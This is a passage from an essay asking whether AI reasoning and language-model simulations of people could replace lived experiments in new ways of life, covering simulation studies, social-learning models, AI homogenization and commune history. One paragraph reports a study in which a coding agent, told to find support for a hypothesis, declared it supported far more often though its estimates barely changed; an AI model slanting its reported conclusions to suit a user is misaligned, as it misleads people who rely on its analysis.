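MacAskill already gave reason, reflection and empathy the leading role in improving moral views. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), one of the essays in *Better Futures*, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill say AI will very likely end up better at ethical reasoning than any human and raise considerations no human would have thought of. They also expect enough computing power for each person to run billions of reflection processes, each simulating that person thinking for millions of years. They quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compared the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. If he is right, people may have disagreed about the good life for centuries only because human brains are bad at the question.

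Some of this is persuasive, because many moral disputes rest on disagreements about facts or on mistakes that people would admit once someone pointed them out. Before emancipation, a careful reasoner could have seen from the runaways that slaves were not content. But even the best reasoner would have had to rely on the experience of the people who fled.

### Whether reflection would bring agreement

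Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people would end up agreeing, even with such help. People today agree about health, wealth and autonomy largely because these are useful for almost any aim. Once technology lets people pursue their ultimate aims directly, the agreement may break down. A life optimized for pleasure might become undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, and someone who thinks a good life is one of satisfied preferences would see little value in it. Some present agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after intense pressure from the US government. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views may move much further apart as they do more.

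Moral realism is the view that there are facts about value that hold whatever anyone thinks, and their main argument covers both the case where it is true and the case where it is false. If realism is true, the correct view may strike most people as so alien that they would refuse to act on it or would avoid learning it. If realism is false, people who start from different values and choose different ways of reflecting have no particular reason to reach the same view. Even two people who both became utilitarians would have to agree on exactly which experiences are best, including kinds nobody has ever had.

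On this argument, an AI system might find the correct ethical view and still be ignored. The argument also counts against lived trials, because if people's most basic values differ, no number of communes will bring them to agree. Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in trade between groups. For example, people with ordinary tastes might take the Milky Way, while total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, take the other galaxies. Both groups must still exist when the bargaining starts, which is a reason to keep options open that doesn't depend on learning.

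Their point about unknown experiences does suggest one limit on reasoning. An AI system could argue that some new state of mind was worth trying. But to conclude that it was better than all the others, the system would need evidence of what the state is like and whether those in it value it. On L. A. Paul's account, people get that evidence by having the experience.

### The Popperian objection

The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* rejects the idea that a theorist can derive the best future. It criticizes "saturationism", MacAskill's proposal that each additional life adds less value the more lives of the same kind exist. He pictures all possible experiences as a map. Each region lights up with its first lives, further copies add little, and the best future lights up most of the map. MacAskill built the theory to fit the moral intuitions that he and his collaborators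 endorse, and he counts ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini among those collaborators.

The institute objects that nobody can draw such a map in advance. It cites Karl Popper's argument that, if human knowledge grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Any ranking of possible futures has to assume what people who have not yet lived will discover and come to value. The institute adds that artisans, traders, families and communities each hold part of the knowledge of what is worth doing, and that much of it "exists only in the doing".

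Popper argues that anyone who could predict a discovery in full would already have made it, so nobody can rank futures using knowledge that nobody has. But a superintelligence could still make the discovery early, by thinking, so the objection depends on the claim about doing. That claim is convincing against one philosopher with a formula, but less so against AI systems that have read much of what people have written and could interview millions of people. The institute also says that people settle what is worth wanting by deliberation, making their case and answering objections, and AI systems could take part in that. How much of people's practical knowledge a machine can pick up from what they say is partly an empirical question, and researchers who use language models to simulate people have begun to answer it.

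### How language models simulate people

In the simplest method, a researcher gives a language model a description of a person and a question, and treats the output as a prediction of that person's answer. A "digital twin" adds a long record of the person's past statements. Researchers can also let simulated people interact. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the field grew from a virtual town of 25 characters to simulated societies of a million. In the town, called Generative Agents, the characters remember events, reflect on them and make plans.

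The best-known study simulating individuals is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for two hours each, and language models then predicted how each person would answer other questions. In the paper's November 2026 revision, simulations based on both the interviews and earlier surveys matched 72.8 percent of people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. A model trained further on other participants' answers reached 75.2 percent. The simulations came close to the practical limit, since people who took the survey again two weeks later matched their own answers only 79.5 percent of the time. But simulations based only on demographic facts already reached 60.4 percent, and the richer information did not improve predictions of choices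 in economic games played for money.

In a harder test, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*) built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. The twins' answers scored 74.8 percent for closeness to the people's answers, compared with 74.6 percent for simulations given only 14 demographic facts and 62.9 percent for random answers. The twins captured differences between people slightly better than those simulations did, but the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's averaged only about 0.20. The twins' answers were also more stereotyped and more rational than the people's. These results are worse than those of Park and colleagues, probably in part because the new studies included unfamiliar material, and a new way of life would be even more unfamiliar.

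### Whether simulations can predict the effects of a change

Someone who joins a commune changes their circumstances, so a useful simulation has to predict how people respond to change. The evidence that simulations can do this is mixed. According to *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), GPT-4's predictions of average effects in 70 preregistered experiments had a correlation of 0.91 with the real effects, after adjustment for measurement error. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated people deliberating about foreign policy, either as equals or as advisers to a leader. In five of six comparisons, a change in the scenario moved the simulated groups in the same direction as the human ones.

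Predicting the size of an effect is harder. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used data on 59,508 people in 62 countries who took part in an experiment on climate attitudes and behavior. Three language models predicted individual answers about as well as simple regressions did, but their errors in predicting the effects of the interventions were twice as large. The predicted effects were hardly more likely to be right in the countries where the simulated answers looked most realistic. The simulated people also acted on their beliefs much more than real people do. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among the real participants and 0.39 in one model's simulation. An experiment in living could easily fail because of the gap between belief and action, since people may sincerely endorse an ideal and find that they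 can't live by it.

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) compared simulations with trials that promoted COVID-19 vaccination in Ghana and Sweden. In Sweden, a small payment raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants whose results the researchers had held back. Four models trained on related studies estimated the effect at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. When the researchers instead trained the models on a pilot sample from the trial itself, the models reproduced overall vaccination rates well but largely copied the pilot's estimates of the effects, including its chance errors. Their forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that no intervention had any effect, although the trials were too small to rule out that the models had learned something. GPT-4o came close to the Swedish result without extra training, estimating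 4.2 points, but its training data may have included the published result.

Most of these models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but the problem Batistoni and colleagues identify does not depend only on a model's ability. When a model is trained to match what people did under existing conditions, many different explanations of their behavior can fit the record, and only a change in conditions will show which is right.

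### Ways of life that nobody has lived

To replace a lived trial, a simulation would also have to show how the participants themselves change over years. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Personas Grow?*, took 100 simulated people through 11 life events, such as marriage, unemployment and the birth of a child, and gave them a personality test before and after each one. Only 11 to 16 percent of the changes fell within the range of average effects found in studies of real people, though many real individuals would fall outside that range too, because people vary widely around the average. The retirement result is more worrying. Real people tend to become less conscientious after they retire, but in all 11 models most of the simulated retirees whose conscientiousness changed became more conscientious. Simulated people's reactions were also three to four times less varied than human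 ones, and a trial needs that variety to show that a life suits Mill but not Roebuck.

Larger models may not fix this soon. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, found that models trained with more computing power got better at simulating opinions and most laboratory behavior. But they improved slowly at predicting how Americans in a panel that began in 1986 would answer questions in 2019. The best model was right 65 percent of the time, and the researchers estimated that accuracy would level off at about 77 percent if present trends continue. The study did not test reasoning models, which might do better. Some results for groups are more encouraging. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) describes a method that takes account of social events and forecasts changes in the values of different social groups up to 34 percent better than the same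 models do without it.

In all these tests, models had to predict changes that real people had already gone through. No such record exists for life in a society where machines do nearly all the work. *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (2026) presents a method for making simulated people develop over time, but it supplies each of them with events from a real person's life, so someone has to live that life first.

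The language model presented in *Lüshi-1840* (2026) is an extreme example of the danger of relying on old records. It is confined to old Chinese texts and reproduces their views on gender and social hierarchy. Researchers who used it to simulate a society of equals would learn mainly what the old writers thought of such a society. A modern model is trained on a much wider range of texts, and it might combine information about monks, retirees and lottery winners into a good guess about life without work, but this would remain a guess until people had tried that life.

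### Why ethics is harder to check than mathematics

AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had long failed to prove, but this does not show that they could settle ethical questions. Mathematicians do not have to trust the system that found a proof, because they agree on what counts as one and can check it line by line or with a proof-checking program. If an AI system concluded that people should give up family life, its critics could check the logic and many of the facts. They could not check its premises about value in the same way, and the Calvinist and the hedonist would accept different premises.

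People rely on experts they cannot check, such as surgeons, because surgeons have a record of patients who recovered. An AI adviser could earn a similar record in ethics only if some people took its advice and others saw how their lives went. Its success in mathematics gives some reason to listen to it, but skill in argument can make a wrong view persuasive. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that the conclusions of a million years of reflection might mean little to the people who receive them. They compare explaining those conclusions to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. Using a smartphone for a year might help the priest understand online privacy better than an explanation would.

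### Which parts of a trial AI could shorten

AI could still save a great deal of time and prevent a great deal of harm. Zhu and colleagues recommend using simulation to choose which experiments to run on people, and planners already use it for practical problems. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes an emergency-planning simulation of about 13,000 people at a graduation ceremony. The founders of a commune could test hundreds of draft constitutions in simulation and reject those under which the money runs out or one faction takes control. They could also record the AI's forecasts in advance so that they could learn from later surprises.

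It is riskier to reject a way of life because a simulation predicts that people would dislike it. A model trained on what white observers wrote about slavery in 1830 might well have predicted that freed people would refuse to work, and planners who believed it would have rejected emancipation. Founders can reasonably drop a plan that would leave its members without food, but they have much less reason to drop one because a simulation predicts that members would be unhappy, since the simulated members' tastes come from existing societies.

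Lived trials seem most likely to be needed to learn how people come to feel after years in a community and what their children think of it. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) notes that today's twins answer without bodily stakes or motivational pressure. Future simulated people might be conscious, with lives that could go well or badly for them. Testing a new way of life on them would then be an experiment in living too. It would raise the same questions about consent, harm and contentment by design, but it could take a commune to its third generation in weeks. Premise 2 would still hold, because someone would have lived the life. But if the results also applied to humans with bodies, there would be much less reason to wait for human communities to produce them.

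## Why trying many ways of life teaches more than trying one

Premise 3 is that people would learn much more from trying many different ways of life side by side than from trying one at a time. The argument needs this premise because, even if people have to live a way of life to learn what it is worth, humanity could keep one until it goes badly and then change it, as a single society often does. Trying many at once does teach more in a wide range of models of learning, but only if the trials really differ, and communities that all consult the same few AI systems may not differ enough.

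### The best of a hundred trials

Suppose the worth of each new way of life is drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single trial averages 0, the best of 10 independent trials averages 1.54, and the best of 100 averages 2.51. If people can recognize the best one and adopt it, they benefit from all the trials, including the 99 that did worse. Each additional trial adds less, though, and the best of 1,000 averages only 3.24.

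The trials may not be independent, because the communities may share a language, a legal system or an adviser. Suppose the results of any two communities have a correlation of 0.75. Three-quarters of the variance then comes from a part common to all the results, which choosing the best community does not improve. The rest comes from each community's own part, which has a standard deviation of √0.25, or 0.5, so the expected gain from 100 trials falls by half, to 1.25. Six independent trials would give about the same gain. At a correlation of 0.5, 100 trials give about the same gain as 16 independent ones.

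A shared mistake is also hard to notice. If all 100 communities make it, none does better by avoiding it, so comparing them will not reveal it. In *Moral Experiments*, Rio Popper and Kaarel Hänni (2023) accept a similar objection to their own view, that ten experiments with the same flaw should change people's minds less than ten with independent flaws.

Nobody has measured the worth of lives on such a scale, so these numbers are only illustrative. The example also uses one ranking for everyone. If different lives suit different people, as Mill thought, variety is worth more than it is in the example, because each person can choose the way of life that worked best for people like them.

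### How a group can settle too early

Anyone who chooses repeatedly between options of unknown quality can either explore less familiar options or exploit the best one known so far. Researchers often study this choice as a "bandit problem", named after "one-armed bandits", a nickname for slot machines. A gambler who always plays the machine that has paid best so far never learns whether another one pays better, but constantly switching wastes money on bad machines. Exploring makes most sense early on, when the results can still guide many later choices, and humanity is still at an early stage if it has a long future.

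The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007) used a bandit problem to study how groups learn. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor 2017) explains his model with a group of doctors. The doctors know that an old drug works half the time. A new drug works 50.1 percent of the time, but as far as they know it might work only 49.9 percent of the time. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence in the new drug. In every round, she gives 1,000 patients whichever drug she thinks is better, then updates her confidence using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with. The doctors learn nothing from results for the old drug, because they already know its success rate. If they all come to prefer the old drug, they stop testing the new one and keep using the worse drug forever.

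When the doctors all share their results, one unlucky batch can turn the whole group against the new drug. If they instead form a ring and see only their two neighbors' results, the bad news reaches few of them and the others go on testing. Zollman found that less connected groups were more likely to reach the right answer but took longer. Custom is like the old drug, and the new drug might be communal living. One widely reported disaster could persuade everybody to stop founding communes, even if communes were slightly better on average.

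Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model under many more conditions and found that keeping results from people helps only when the group is small, data are scarce and the options are nearly equal. With ten doctors, the ring's advantage fell below 2 percentage points once the new drug worked 51 percent of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5 percent. The advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 100 doctors and the original drugs, the fully connected group found the right answer in 99.12 percent of runs and the ring in 100 percent, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average instead of 20.

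Experiments in living have some of these features. Few communities attempt any given way of life, each attempt may take a generation to produce a result, and luck affects the outcome. But some differences between ways of life are large. People could discover that slaves preferred freedom without being shielded from other people's results. Rosenstock and colleagues also warn that nobody has a good sense of which real communities such models represent.

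In all the models they discuss, however, a group needs a period in which its members pursue different options. They point out that stubborn or curious members can provide this by continuing to test an option that looks worse, so nobody has to hide any data. This helps the argument as a whole, because premise 4 requires communities to see one another's results.

Seeing what other people chose, without seeing how it went, can be worse than seeing nothing. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025), a survey of research on social learning, gives an example in which people take turns drawing three marbles from a bag in private and then announcing whether they think it holds more red or more blue. You are fourth in line and draw two blue and one red, but the three people before you have all announced red. The first must have drawn at least two reds, which cancels your own draw, and the second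 announcement adds a little more evidence for red. So you announce red, and everyone after you does the same. The group can be wrong even when its combined draws point to the right answer.

Customs can spread because people do what their parents did. A million people who follow a custom for this reason add very little to the evidence from the first few who tried it.

### Diverse searchers and disagreement about the goal

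People choosing how to live search among many options. Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004) simulated this kind of search in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They gave each of 2,000 points on a ring a random value. Each simulated searcher had its own rule, such as checking the points 1, 4 and 11 steps ahead, moving whenever one had a higher value, and stopping when none did. In a team, each searcher started where the previous one had stopped. Teams of ten searchers picked at random tended to reach higher values than teams of the ten searchers that did best alone. The best searchers used similar rules, so they got stuck at the same points.

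Hong and Page also proved that, under certain conditions, a large enough team picked at random from a big enough pool of searchers will almost certainly beat an equally large team of the best individuals. The conditions include that no searcher always finds the highest point alone, and that from every lower point at least one searcher in the pool can find an improvement.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem's assumptions contain its conclusion. If some searcher can always improve on any point below the top, a team that includes every kind of searcher always reaches the top. The theorem compares this team with a team of the best individuals, who are all copies of a single searcher when the pool is large enough. The copies add nothing, so the second team sometimes fails to reach the top.

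Thompson is right that this gives no independent reason to think diverse groups of real people do better. The simulation is better evidence, but it applies only to hard problems. Zollman notes that if the landscape of options has one smooth hill, any reasonable search will find the top and diversity adds little. To support premise 3, defenders of diversity need to show that the landscape of ways of life has many separate peaks and that different communities get stuck in different places.

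The political philosopher Gerald Gaus argued in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) that possible societies form a rugged landscape, in which higher ground represents a better society. Institutions work together, so changing one can make a society worse unless others change too. A society that only takes steps that look like improvements may therefore end up on a low hill, better off than similar societies but worse off than some very different ones. People also know much more about societies similar to their own than about distant ones. Communities with different outlooks will explore different parts of the landscape and can report what they find.

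But Gaus saw a serious problem in applying Hong and Page's theorem to societies. The theorem assumes that all searchers agree on how good each option is, but people with different outlooks often disagree about what is valuable. A Calvinist may think a way of life is among the best when a hedonist thinks it is among the worst. The diversity that widens the search therefore also prevents people from agreeing on what they are searching for. Gaus concluded that people should give up on reaching a shared ideal and live under common rules that let them pursue different ones.

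This limits premise 3, but only partly. Communities that disagree about which way of life is best can still agree that hunger and terror are bad. They can also use one another's discoveries for their own purposes. An atheist commune, for example, could learn from monasteries how to hold property in common. But on questions where their standards have nothing in common, a hundred communities are running a hundred separate searches, so the best-of-100 calculation does not apply.

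### Whether AI makes trials more alike

If the founders of most new communities ask the same few AI models how to organize them, the communities may be very similar from the start. No study has measured this for ways of life, but several have measured how varied AI-generated ideas are in simpler tasks.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests drawn from real conversations and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They scored how similar the answers were by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In 79 percent of cases, a single model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river, and a smaller group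 compared it to a weaver.

The 0.8 figure should not be used as the correlation in the earlier example, because two plans can be worded alike and still turn out very differently. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) also argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of the measured similarity comes simply from answering the same question. They took pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found that between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs also scored above 0.8. Ordinary pairs of answers to the same request did so two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is smaller than the original comparison suggested.

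The river metaphor dominated, appearing in 80.5 percent of answers from 15 newer models and 90.2 percent of those from 43 of the original models. The remaining answers contained many rare alternatives, and Schaeffer and colleagues got more variety by changing the request. Across twelve topics, their most effective wordings reduced the share of the most common idea from 48 percent of classifiable answers to about 35 percent, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

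Neither team knows how varied human answers would have been, and people might also have often chosen the river, since it is one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers from people online in a small pilot, but they suspected that AI had written most of them and so did not use them as a baseline.

Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, do have a human comparison. Native and non-native English writers composed metaphors without AI, with ideas supplied by AI, or with AI help only in explaining metaphors they had thought of themselves. Dong and Yakura then measured how close each metaphor was to the average of the others, so that higher numbers mean less variety:

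| How people wrote | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| With AI's ideas | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| Own ideas, AI help with explanations | 0.426 | 0.409 |

When AI supplied the ideas, both groups' metaphors became more alike, and the non-native speakers' were no longer detectably more varied. When people supplied the ideas, most of the variety remained, though AI made their explanations more uniform. Dong and Yakura also had language models simulate each writer, and the best simulation had only 75.3 percent of the variety of the people who wrote without AI. If the same holds for ways of life, founders who draft their own plans and then ask AI to find the flaws will preserve more variety than founders who ask AI for a plan.

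Other experiments are more favorable to AI. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), players guessed a hidden word over ten rounds of ten guesses and scored points for how close in meaning each guess was. People who played all ten rounds alone made the most varied guesses, of which 86 percent were unique. People who could see earlier players' best guesses made less varied guesses but did better. In all-AI groups, only 37 percent of guesses were unique, and the players nearly always stayed close to the best guess so far. Mixed groups of people and AI players performed best, combining human exploration with AI's skill at following up a good lead. Their average score was 87.8, against 65.3 for one AI model playing alone and 72.8 for a mixture of two AI models.

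*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems varied their methods at least as much as people did. The researchers ran two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy, a question 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Codex's methods were about as diverse as the human teams'. Claude Code tried an average of 53 statistical models per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a sample of the human teams. Both agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones, but on a combined measure of support for social policy they departed from human practice in the same direction, as correlated advisers would.

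Alizadeh and colleagues also told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis. The share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10 to 90 percent, while the estimates hardly changed. So communities might try very different ways of life and still draw the same wrong lesson if they all asked one AI system to interpret the results.

### When AI learns from the people it advises

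Over longer periods, AI systems might also narrow people's beliefs by repeating those beliefs back to them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this mathematically. In the model, many people and one AI system estimate an unknown quantity. The people make noisy measurements and also consult the AI system, which has learned its estimate from them. They treat that estimate as independent evidence, so they count their own beliefs twice.

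Let *N* − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the AI system gives to each person's opinion, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the system's. Each time opinions pass from the people to the system and back, the weight of old opinions is multiplied by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this number is 1 or less, new measurements eventually outweigh old opinions and everyone reaches the truth. If it is greater than 1, the weight of recycled opinions grows faster than new evidence arrives, and the group settles on a false answer. With 100 people, this happens if both weights exceed 0.1.

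The researchers also simulated 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority that had access to their views. On each of four controversial topics, the group converged on a position close to one extreme. The evidence from real users is mixed. In a year of conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models, the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages fell over time with GPT-4 but rose with GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward at each of the three model updates they had data for. When they tracked the most active users individually, all six measures pointed the same way, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers call this early-stage evidence.

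The mathematical result depends on people neither talking to one another nor allowing for the fact that AI has learned from them. Real people do some of both. Still, in the model, running more trials cannot correct a group above the threshold, because everyone interprets the new evidence in light of the same opinion, which AI learned from them and repeated back. Communities that use different AI systems, or that settle some questions without AI, would be a safeguard against this even if their ways of life were otherwise ordinary.

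### Europe's diversity and China's unity

Mill believed that Europe had progressed because of its variety and that China had stagnated for lack of it. Some modern historians support the European half of his claim. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), Joel Mokyr argues that Europe's division into rival states meant that no ruler could suppress a new idea everywhere. Thinkers in trouble at home could move or publish abroad, as Descartes and Pierre Bayle did in the Dutch Republic. Scholars also read and criticized one another across borders, in a network they called the Republic of Letters, so good ideas spread. Walter Scheidel gives more weight to politics. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), he argues that Europe's later growth depended on nobody rebuilding the Roman Empire, while one dynasty after another reunified China.

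Few historians would now call imperial China stationary. Under the Song dynasty (960–1279), it was far ahead of Europe in printing, gunpowder and iron production. Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that China's richest regions were about as prosperous as England until the late eighteenth century, and that England then pulled ahead largely because of its coal and its access to American land. Political division was also not enough by itself to bring about industrialization. After Rome fell, Europe was divided for more than a thousand years before it industrialized, and India was divided for much of its history.

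Mokyr's account fits these cases best, because he thinks Europe needed both separate states and a shared intellectual life. This is consistent with the word-guessing experiment, in which people who learned from earlier players did better than isolated people whose guesses were more varied. But Europe and China differed in many other ways, and one comparison cannot show which difference mattered. Mokyr and Scheidel are also explaining science and wealth, not the discovery of better ways to live. By MacAskill's standard, Europe's faster growth does not show that Europeans lived better, and the competition that contributed to that growth also led to centuries of war and colonial conquest.

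China's Hundred Schools of Thought, a period that ended in the third century BCE, is one of the best examples of diversity in ideas about how to live. Confucians, Mohists, Daoists and Legalists competed to advise rulers. MacAskill compares the present to this period, since many moral worldviews are now competing and none has won. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, notes that much of the period is also known as the Warring States period. He sees the same combination of intellectual fertility and constant war in Machiavelli's Italy and perhaps in ancient India. The Chinese period ended when the state of Qin conquered its rivals and suppressed competing schools, which did not test the schools' merits.

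Schliesser infers only that the absence of an empire helps diversity, not that diversity requires war, which few people would accept for its sake. He names other possible sources of pluralism. Max Weber attributed it to the division of labor, and Plato and al-Farabi to the freedom and varied upbringing found in democracies. Schliesser faults MacAskill for paying so little attention to the institutions that could sustain diversity, and for treating technology as the cause of lock-in. The technology of writing helped empires rule, but it also led to much greater cultural variety. The experiments on AI likewise suggest that its effect depends a good deal on how people use it.

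### Why too few people experiment

Even in a free and peaceful society, people will probably try too few new ways of life, because those who try them bear the losses while everyone can learn from the results. Suppose a community's present way of life is one standard deviation better than the average untried one. A new way of life picked at random has about a 16 percent chance of being better still. Trying it for one generation loses the community one standard deviation on average. Afterwards the community can keep whichever way of life proved better, for an average gain of 0.083 standard deviations per generation, so it needs 12 generations to recover the loss.

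Now suppose 100 other communities are watching, and the new life would suit them equally well. Together they can expect to gain about 8.3 units in every later generation without risking anything. The trial is well worth it for the communities as a whole, but not for whichever goes first. Economists call something a public good when people can benefit from it without contributing to it, and Zollman describes exploration in such models as a public good that individuals may supply too little of. The metaphor experiment contained a similar conflict. Independent raters gave writers higher marks for creativity when AI supplied the ideas, so most writers had a reason to use it even though it reduced the variety available to everyone.

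Popper and Hänni argue that society should subsidize moral experiments for this reason. To illustrate the value of moral information, they imagine someone who thinks a vegan life is equally likely to be a million units better or a million units worse than one that includes meat. This person could find out which is true by taking a butchery class that costs 100 units. Choosing at random would be right only half the time, so the class is worth 500,000 units minus the fee. People who hear what this person learned could benefit too.

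They also propose relatively light punishment for moral pioneers in new fields such as gene editing and AI, even when the mistakes are large. This is much harder to accept. Popper and Hänni distinguish moral experiments from Mill's experiments in living. In their central cases, a person does something to learn whether it is wrong, and so accepts a real chance of wronging somebody. A child harmed by gene editing never volunteered for the experiment, and lighter punishment would benefit the experimenter without helping the child.

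The case for a subsidy is stronger when adults risk mainly their own welfare. A society could offer them land, a guaranteed income and a way back to ordinary life if the experiment fails. A society made rich by AI could afford to do this for many communities. But paying for any new community might produce dozens of near copies, and the best-of-100 example implies that these would teach people very little. Giving priority to trials that differ from existing ones would do more good, although whoever judged the differences would influence which lives people try.

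## Whether communities can stay stable long enough to be tested

Outsiders can learn from a trial, as premise 4 requires, only if it lasts long enough to produce results. A commune can find out within a year whether its members can share a kitchen, but it needs about 25 years to find out what its children think of the life, because they have to grow up, decide whether to stay and perhaps start families of their own. Its rules also have to stay roughly the same during that time, or nobody will know what the children were judging. If most communities break up or change their rules sooner, outsiders will learn little about which ways of life are good, though they will learn a lot about why communities fail.

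### Owen's two communities

Robert Owen ran one community that lasted and another that quickly failed. At New Lanark, which he managed for about 25 years from 1800, he stopped employing children under ten, opened a school and shortened the working day. He hung a colored wooden block beside each worker to show how the worker had behaved the day before. When an American embargo cut off his cotton supply, he paid wages for four months while the mills were idle. The business made money, and the village remained stable.

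But New Lanark was a company village of about 2,000 people, most of whom depended on Owen's firm for both their jobs and their homes. Villagers who disliked his rules could leave, but they could not vote to change them. Owen's control was also limited by his partners, who for a time included Jeremy Bentham and had put up much of the money. In 1824 some of them made him cut back the school's music and dancing and add Bible reading.

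In 1825 Owen bought the village of New Harmony, Indiana, and invited almost anyone who liked his ideas to live there as equals. Nearly a thousand people came. His son Robert Dale Owen later described them as a mix of radicals, sincere believers, lazy theorists and a few swindlers. They went through several constitutions, quarreled over who was doing the work and split into smaller communities. By mid-1827 they had given up, and Owen had lost most of his fortune.

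People learned different things from this failure. Josiah Warren, who had lived there, blamed common property for suppressing the differences between people, and he later founded communities of individual owners. Owen thought people brought up to compete had not been ready for cooperation. The collapse fits both explanations. New Harmony did not last long enough to show how children raised there would have turned out.

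Owen had bought the village from the Harmony Society, a German Protestant sect that also held its property in common. The Harmonists moved back to Pennsylvania and kept their community going until 1905. But they had given up sex and marriage in 1807, so although the community lasted a century, it did not show what life there would be like for its members' grandchildren.

### Which communes last

The contrast at New Harmony fits a wider pattern. The anthropologist Richard Sosis studied 200 communes founded in the United States, mostly in the nineteenth century, and found that 39 percent of the religious ones lasted 20 years, compared with 6 percent of the secular ones. At those rates, people would have to found about 26 religious communes, or about 167 secular ones, for ten to last that long.

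In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) examined whether communes lasted longer when they demanded more of their members. A commune needs people to work for one another even though each could do less and still eat. On their theory, strict rules and rituals help because following them is a sign of commitment that is hard to fake. People who will give up alcohol, dress as the group requires and cut their ties with outsiders probably don't plan to live off other members' work. Among the 83 nineteenth-century communes in the study, religious communes that demanded more lasted longer, but stricter secular communes did not. One possible reason is that people accept a sacrifice more readily when they believe God wants it than when a committee has voted for it.

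Other studies make religion look less decisive. Thies's *The Success of American Communes* analyzed 281 communes founded between 1683 and 1937. Communes were more likely to succeed if they belonged to a pietist sect (a Protestant movement that stressed personal devotion) or had practices that bound members to the group. But they also did better if they let members keep some private property, so not every kind of strictness helped. Bader, Mencken and Parker's *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* studied 454 modern American communes and found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival after accounting for other characteristics. Communes that were larger, older or owned their land were more likely to survive.

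The studies cover different periods and define success differently, so they do not strictly contradict one another. Religion may also help indirectly, such as by attracting enough members. The nineteenth-century pattern may also hold for new communities, which would be a problem for premise 4. Strict and devout ways of life would then reach their third generation far more often than easygoing ones. An easygoing commune might be a better place to live but disappear before anyone could find out, and a comparison of only the survivors would miss it.

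### How the kibbutz kept its members

The Israeli kibbutz is probably the best example of a secular way of life that lasted. The first kibbutz dates from 1910, and about a century later some 120,000 people lived in 268 kibbutzim. In the traditional kibbutz, members shared income equally, owned no property, ate together and raised their children collectively. They could leave whenever they liked, and all of them learned something about life outside through army service.

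Economists would expect such an arrangement to lose its most capable members, who can earn more elsewhere. *The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky, 2008) found that it did. In the census records Abramitzky linked, 343 of the 1,577 people living on a kibbutz in 1983 had left by 1995, and the better educated and more skilled were the most likely to leave. If that loss of about 2 percent a year continued for 25 years, about 60 percent of the original members would remain. That is enough to sustain a community, but perhaps not one that depends on its most skilled members. The period includes a severe financial crisis, and a reviewer of Abramitzky's book *The Mystery of the Kibbutz* advises care in applying figures from those years to a longer history.

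More people would probably have left kibbutzim if leaving had been easier. Abramitzky told Stanford Magazine that members who leave can take their brains with them, but "you can't take your house or your share of the kibbutz swimming pool". Parents on a kibbutz had no savings to give a child who wanted to start again in Tel Aviv. For many years kibbutzim also discouraged higher education, which would have made their members more employable elsewhere. Rich kibbutzim kept members more easily because leavers gave up more. Commitment also helped, but it weakened with each generation because later generations were born into the life the founders had chosen.

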